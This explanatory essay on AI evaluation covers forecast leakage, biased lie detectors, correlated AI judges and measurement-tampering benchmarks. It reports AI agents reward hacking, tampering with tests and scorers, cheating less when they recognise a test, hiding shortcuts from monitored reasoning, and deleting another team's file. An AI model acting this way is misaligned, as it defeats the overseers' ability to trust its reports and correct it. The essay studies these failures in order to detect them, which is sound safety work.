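A measured Brier score of 0.15 could come from a model with an error of 0.15 and no memory of the outcomes, or equally from one whose error of 0.25 was reduced by 0.10 because it remembered outcomes. Zhang and Stadie prove that no one can distinguish these cases from the forecasts and outcomes alone.

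Even a weak memory of an outcome can greatly reduce a forecast's measured error. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth reduces its Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w).

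To test better methods, Zhang and Stadie created leakage deliberately. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, including invented news reports about the forecasting questions. One copy's reports stated the outcomes, while the other's covered the same topics with the outcomes removed, so both copies learned about recent events but only one learned the answers. On questions with 64 reports each, the copy that had seen the outcomes had a Brier score 0.063 better than the other. On questions with no reports, the two copies' scores did not differ significantly.

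Without such a twin, researchers can look for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, because memory of outcomes should stop abruptly there while general knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop for GPT-5.5, of 0.078 (0.057 to 0.124), when they compared it with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. However, only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller, non-significant difference. This is moderate evidence of leakage, and it does not show how much GPT-5.5's scores on older questions are inflated.

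The method also depends on knowing the model's cutoff. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was in November, and it could then give the date of a summit on 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody later adds newer information to its instructions.

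### Detectors trained on planted examples

Planted examples can also be confounded. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, 83% of the reports that stated outcomes said "no". The model that read them became more inclined to answer "no" in general. This made its forecasts worse on later questions and so exaggerated the drop at the cutoff, which was 0.052, while the average benefit from the planted answers was only 0.024. Zhang and Stadie could discover this because they knew which answers they had planted.

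A lie detector for AI systems can fail in the same way. Researchers usually need examples of lies to train one, so they instruct or train a model to lie. Suppose they collect 500 lies, mostly by asking a model to play a dishonest salesman, and 500 honest answers, mostly to ordinary questions. Sales talk appears in 450 of the lies and 50 of the honest answers. A detector that recognises only sales talk would have an AUROC of 0.90, even though it has learned nothing about lying. If developers later used the detector on a coding agent that hides a failed test, the detector would do no better than chance.

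This resembles the network that seemed to detect BRAF mutations by recognising MSI, and the first remedy is again to calculate the AUROC separately for each group, here answers with and without sales talk. In this example it would be 0.5 in both groups. Researchers can also collect a lie and an honest answer to each prompt, so that the examples are matched from the start, as Zhang and Stadie's two sets of reports were. Varying why the model lies, what it lies about and how researchers get it to lie also helps, as does keeping whole types of lie out of training for use in the test.

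A detector that fails on a new type of lie has probably learned something too narrow. One that succeeds on several new types deserves more trust, but those lies may still share a feature because researchers planned them all.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

When no measurement is available, developers often ask a second AI model to judge the first. Suppose that two judges each get a share p of yes-or-no questions wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

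p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that both judges are wrong if their errors are independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. With p at 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both judges are wrong 5.5% of the time (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) instead of 1%.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges agree | 82% | 91% |
| Both are wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Wrong when they agree | 1.2% | 6.0% |

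Correlated judges agree more often, so they look more reliable to anyone who can see only their verdicts. Adding more judges may not help much. For example, if each judge is wrong 10% of the time, and all of them effectively copy one verdict on half of the questions but err independently on the rest, then the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. Even ten such judges will all be wrong together about 5% of the time.

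In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. They found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. A newer pair of judges could therefore be more accurate individually but less independent.

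The audit of search engines by El Lahib and colleagues may contain a shared error. They used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge which pages leaked an answer and to make forecasts from those pages. If it misread a page, it might have made the same mistake in both roles. They acknowledge this and recommend using different models. They also compared the judge with two people on 134 pages. It gave the same grade on 76.1% of them, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. This is reasonable evidence that the judge could recognise leaks, but it does not show whether its remaining errors overlapped with the forecaster's.

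Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how much two judges' errors overlap. If each judge gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 55 that both get wrong, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Some correlation is normal even for judges with nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. If both judges are always right on half of the questions and each is independently wrong on 20% of the rest, the correlation is 0.11. The overlap may also be larger on questions that nobody can check, so researchers should measure it on the hardest questions with known answers.

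### Ten papers with the same assumption

Shared errors matter most when people combine many pieces of evidence into one decision. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI systems do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. They assume that these systems are not trying to deceive anyone, but argue that the research could still support a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

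Ten papers may each give evidence that a new system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be wrong together. As an invented example, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone sees the papers. Each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. All ten results are reassuring.

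If the studies are independent, each result triples the odds of safety over scheming, and ten results reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming system would then pass each study as easily as a safe one, the chance of scheming is about 9%. Adding 100 more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

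Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be more common in AI research than in human research, because many copies of a model have the same weights and training data. Human reviewers may miss these errors because developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. This training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the reviewers' errors overlap with the systems' errors.

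One objection is that human scientists also share assumptions, and science progresses anyway. Physicists long believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept that later evidence often corrects such mistakes, but point out that with a dangerous AI system, the evidence might come only after people have started using it. A more direct reply is Leike's view that safety research is easier to evaluate than to produce. If that is right, reviewers with good AI assistance could find the weak assumption in time. But each reviewer would have to look for what the papers have in common, as well as mistakes in each one.

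The argument shows that overlapping errors could make a safety assessment far too confident, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how large the overlap is. They suggest testing AI systems on completed research projects whose results came out after the systems' training cutoffs. The answers would be known, but the test would need the same precautions against leakage as a backtest of forecasts.

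Safety engineering also has a method for mapping which pieces of evidence depend on each other. In the example, the map would show that all ten papers rest on one theory, so the most useful next study would test the theory itself. If that study reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall from 9% to about 1%.

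## What changes when the system being checked can affect the measurement?

Training a slide-reading network on thousands of DNA results can make its output match the sequencer's more often, but it cannot teach the network to change the sequencer's results. A survival prediction can change a patient's outcome only if a doctor acts on it. An AI agent acts directly, by editing files, running commands and sending messages. If developers reward it whenever a check gives a good result, training will strengthen any action that leads to that result, including interfering with the check.

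*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the appearance of a good result instead of achieving one. A coding model might do this by forcing its tests to pass. Tampering is one form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Writing code that works only on the tested inputs is also reward hacking, but it leaves the tests intact.

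Training can favour tampering even if the system has no wish to deceive anyone. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 when the measurement looks good. Honest work achieves this with probability q. Tampering achieves it too unless the overseers notice, which happens with probability d and costs the agent a penalty L. Tampering earns more on average if

(1 − d) − dL > q, or d < (1 − q)/(1 + L).

If the penalty for being caught is 1, an agent that can do the task honestly 90% of the time gains from tampering only if the overseers catch less than 5% of attempts. If it can do the task honestly only 10% of the time, it gains from tampering as long as they catch less than 45%. The incentive to tamper is therefore strongest on hard tasks, where people are also least able to judge the work by inspection.

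### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner watches through a camera. If someone steals the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it, the owner sees nothing wrong. But the AI has to predict the effects of its actions to run the vault, so it may well contain the information that the diamond is gone. The report is about how people could get that information out of the AI.

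The owner could train the system to answer questions, but she can mark its answers only in cases she understands. In those cases, "Is the diamond there?" and "Would the owner think the diamond is there?" have the same answer, so training rewards the system equally for answering either question. The answers differ only when something has fooled the owner, and then she marks the wrong answer as correct.

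This is a kind of confounding, like the link between BRAF mutations and MSI. Researchers could separate those two by sequencing tumours that had one without the other, but the owner has no measurement equivalent to sequencing.

### Why more sensors may not help

She could install a second camera and put a scale under the diamond. If each of the three sensors wrongly indicated a diamond 1% of the time, and their faults were independent, all three would be wrong together one time in a million.

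That calculation works for accidents but not for tampering. If the system gets its reward only when all three sensors indicate a diamond, fooling one of them brings no reward, and training will favour methods that fool all three. This may be easy if the sensors send their readings to the same computer, where changing one file could be enough. Protection against tampering depends on how many separate things the system would have to do, and how hard each one is. A scale with its own power supply that reports to another company would probably add more protection than ten more cameras on the same cable.

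Different sensors can also expose a failed attempt. If the camera shows a diamond and the scale reads zero, the owner knows something is wrong. But even very different sensors can all be fooled at once, for example by a glass replica of the right weight. Adding a hardness test would expose the glass, but not a replica made of something harder.

### Four datasets with known answers

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the thought experiment testable by building four text datasets. Every case has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. Each dataset has a trusted set of simple cases, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set of harder cases, where they sometimes do not. A case whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it did not. A detector has to tell real positives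 from fake ones without having seen the true answers for any untrusted case.

The split simulates a situation developers might face. They may understand an AI system's actions well while it is still imitating people, but much less well after reinforcement learning has changed its behaviour.

In the diamond dataset, each case is a short Python program. The vault is a list that contains a diamond object, and a "protector" and a "robber" take turns changing it. Three measurements check the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness of any object in it, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector makes the shine check always return the right value, replaces the printed description with a fixed one, and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still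 positive.

The training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10,000 have three positive measurements. These are real for 8,000 programs and fake for 2,000, so anyone who relied on them would be wrong one time in five. Another 3,000 untrusted programs have both positive and negative measurements, and 7,000 have only negative ones.

The other datasets are less like a vault:

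- **Generated stories.** The language model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to make a certain profit, and that sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead. GPT-4 also predicted what the auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank, and in the transaction records.
- **Text properties.** A language model rewrites a passage according to a list of rules, such as adding joy, predictions and a film reference if the passage meets a certain condition. The detector has to work out whether the passage met that condition or other rules produced similar changes.
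- **Function correctness.** The measurements are software tests, and the detector has to work out whether the code is right. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

In the stories, GPT-4 produced both the measurements and the "truth" about whether the company had the money, so the two may share errors. In the function dataset, wrong functions pass because the tests cover too few inputs, which isn't tampering in the ordinary sense.

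### Looking for tampering inside the model

The detectors start from a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict that a robbed vault will still pass all three checks, the model may have to represent both the missing diamond and the trick. Roger and colleagues hoped to find that information in the model's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a case. They mostly used probes, simple classifiers trained on these features.

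The probes were compared with two baselines. One is to train the whole model on the trusted set alone, in the hope that what it learns carries over to the untrusted cases. The other is to train it to predict all the measurements, in the hope that it will be more confident about real positives than fake ones.

A slightly more advanced method keeps the measurement predictor fixed and trains a new probe on the trusted set. The risk is that the probe learns only whether all the measurements will be positive, since this always matches the truth there. Probing after concept erasure tries to prevent this by removing that information first. If h is the list of features for a case, the method replaces it with

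h′ = h − (h·n)n.

Here n is a unit vector that points from the average features of untrusted cases with at least one negative measurement toward the average features of those with only positive ones. The formula removes the part of h that lies along n. A probe trained on the rest might have to use information about the diamond itself.

Probing for evidence of tampering uses cases where the measurements disagree. If a vault passes the shine test but fails the other two, tampering has probably occurred. The researchers train a probe to tell such cases from trusted ones, then apply it to cases where all the measurements are positive. This works if failed and successful tampering look alike inside the model. If a system tampered only when it could fool every sensor, the probe would have no examples of tampering to learn from.

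Dirtiness probing trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, whether real or fake, in the hope that the fake ones will look less like the trusted ones. Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, but leaves out the untrusted cases where at least one was negative. This is meant to make the prediction depend less on signs of tampering and more on whether the diamond is there.

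### How close the detectors came

Roger and colleagues mainly scored detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. To estimate the best score a detector could reach, they also trained detectors on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting single measurements | What worked best | Compared with the ceiling |
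|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.97 | Four methods clearly beat the baselines | The paper gives conflicting accounts |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | Probing for evidence of tampering | Well below |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Probing for evidence of tampering | Well below |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | The simple baselines | Well below |

One passage of the paper reports that no method came close to the ceiling on the diamond dataset, but another reports that four did. Either way, the results show that a model trained only on measurements can contain usable information about whether those measurements are right.

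The other results are less encouraging. On the stories, some probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fake positives above real ones more often than not. They had learned a pattern from the simple stories that was reversed in the complicated ones. On the function dataset, the model predicted both the measurements and the truth poorly, which probably explains most of the failure, since a detector cannot extract information that the model does not have.

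If tampering were rare, most alarms would be false, as with rare tumour types. For example, if 1% of the cases with all-positive measurements were fake, and a detector caught 90% of the fake cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones, about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

### Doubts about the benchmark

Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so no AI system was trying to avoid their detectors. They suggest testing the detectors on agents that lose reward for actions a detector would flag. They also expect their simple methods to fail seriously in some central cases of tampering. They consider the text and function datasets especially unrealistic because failed tampering never leaves strong evidence in them.

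The diamond test also left out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even if the diamond were gone. This might happen if the protector had tampered with a sensor but the robber then failed. A tampering detector could raise an alarm in such a case even though the diamond is safe. Leaving these cases out is reasonable if the aim is to discourage tampering, but it makes the score less informative about whether the diamond is there.

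Readers of the researchers' summary raised broader objections. One thought the distinction between measurement tampering and other reward hacking was too unclear, and the function dataset supports this complaint. The same reader doubted that people could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do, and was disappointed that few others had used the benchmark. The doubt about measurements seems justified for tasks like pension reform, where even an untampered measurement would come too late. It is less convincing for concrete, short-term outcomes, such as whether a power plant is generating electricity.

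Another reader asked what would happen if the system running the power plant did harm somewhere that no sensor covered. One of the researchers replied that an AI system would probably have to take many smaller actions first, and that sensors could detect the effects of these actions in the part of the world it could already influence. The researcher accepted that this argument does not cover a system that can escape in a few steps.

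### Agents that cheat of their own accord

Researchers no longer have to write all their own examples of cheating, because they can catch agents doing it. One way is to give agents coding problems that have no honest solution, so that any pass must come from a trick. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of such problems, or 20.0% when its instructions discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, or 37.5% when discouraged. Both models had to choose between cheating and failing, so these rates are weak evidence of how often they cheat on ordinary problems.

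Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Such large differences suggest that frequent cheating is avoidable. But the figures cover more than measurement tampering. In one run, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

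METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in July in which OpenAI agents tried to fool or tamper with a benchmark's automated scorer.

Low scores are also harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could greatly understate how often the model cheats elsewhere. OpenAI also lists awareness of being evaluated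 among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra.

peralice also nearly missed some of the cheating. An automated grader had marked several runs as cheating, and after skimming Fable 5.2's own explanations, peralice took these for false alarms. A closer look showed that the explanations gave slightly different numbers from the ones in the code, which changed what the solutions did. The code was a separate source of truth about the explanation, but only for someone who compared the two.

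### When a penalty hides the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and for some of them this reasoning describes the shortcuts they are about to take. Reading it is therefore a useful way to find reward hacking. Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can make the reasoning less reliable for this purpose.

Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, while honest work succeeds 30% of the time and so earns 0.3 on average. Developers subtract 0.8 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. Taking the shortcut openly now earns 0.2, less than honest work. But taking it without mentioning it still earns 1, so training favours taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the reasoning.

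Google found something like this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Training in that run put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
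| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that reward hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46.

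In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the change, although it comes from only one pair of runs. Even with the pressure, the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of hacks at the end of the run.

Google could detect the problem because it had a second measurement, the solutions themselves, to compare with the reasoning.

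### Keeping some measurements out of training

When a measurement affects the reward, a system's score can rise because its work improves or because it learns to raise the score without improving the work. A score that never affects the reward should rise mainly when the work improves, so developers should keep some measurements out of training and compare them with those that affect the reward.

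For software, evaluators can write 200 tests, choose 100 at random for training and keep the rest hidden. If the agent's code then passes 95% of the training tests but only 70% of the hidden ones, the gap is too large to come from chance differences between the two sets, so the code must be fitted to the training tests in some way, though not necessarily by tampering. A small gap is less informative, because an agent that has altered the program that runs all the tests will raise both pass rates. The hidden tests should therefore run on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.

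The agent also should not be able to work out what the hidden tests contain. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they do not end up in training data, but a capable model could still guess that it is being tested, or what sort of test its developers would probably hide.

A subtler problem arises when developers use the hidden measurement to choose which model to release. Suppose they train 100 versions of an agent. Twenty never cheat, 70 cheat in ways that the hidden check detects, and 10 cheat in ways that it misses. The developers release only versions that pass:

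| | All versions | Versions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never cheat | 20 | 20 |
| Cheat detectably | 70 | 0 |
| Cheat undetectably | 10 | 10 |
| Share that cheat | 80% | 33% |
| Share of cheating versions that the check catches | 87.5% | 0% |

The selection was worthwhile, because it reduced the share of cheating versions from 80% to 33%. But the check can no longer provide any evidence about the remaining versions, and running it again would not help, because they did not pass by luck. Although the check caught 87.5% of cheating versions, a developer would be badly wrong to take a pass as strong evidence of honesty.

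The same thing can happen without formal selection. If a model fails the hidden check, developers may change the training data and try again until a version passes. Even Roger and colleagues used the true answers for untrusted cases to decide which detection methods to include in the main part of the paper, so the published results may make the methods look slightly better than they are.

Selection still puts much less pressure on a check than training does. Choosing one of 100 versions passes on at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information from the check, while using the check as a pass-or-fail reward for a million attempts could pass on up to a million. Training can also turn detectable cheating into undetectable cheating, whereas selection can only choose among versions that already exist.

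Experiments are needed to find out how much pressure a particular check can withstand. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and this method might help. Until those experiments are done, developers could use one hidden check to choose between versions and a different one, preferably run by another organisation, to decide whether to release the chosen version. If that version fails and they train another, they have started selecting on the second check too and will need a third.
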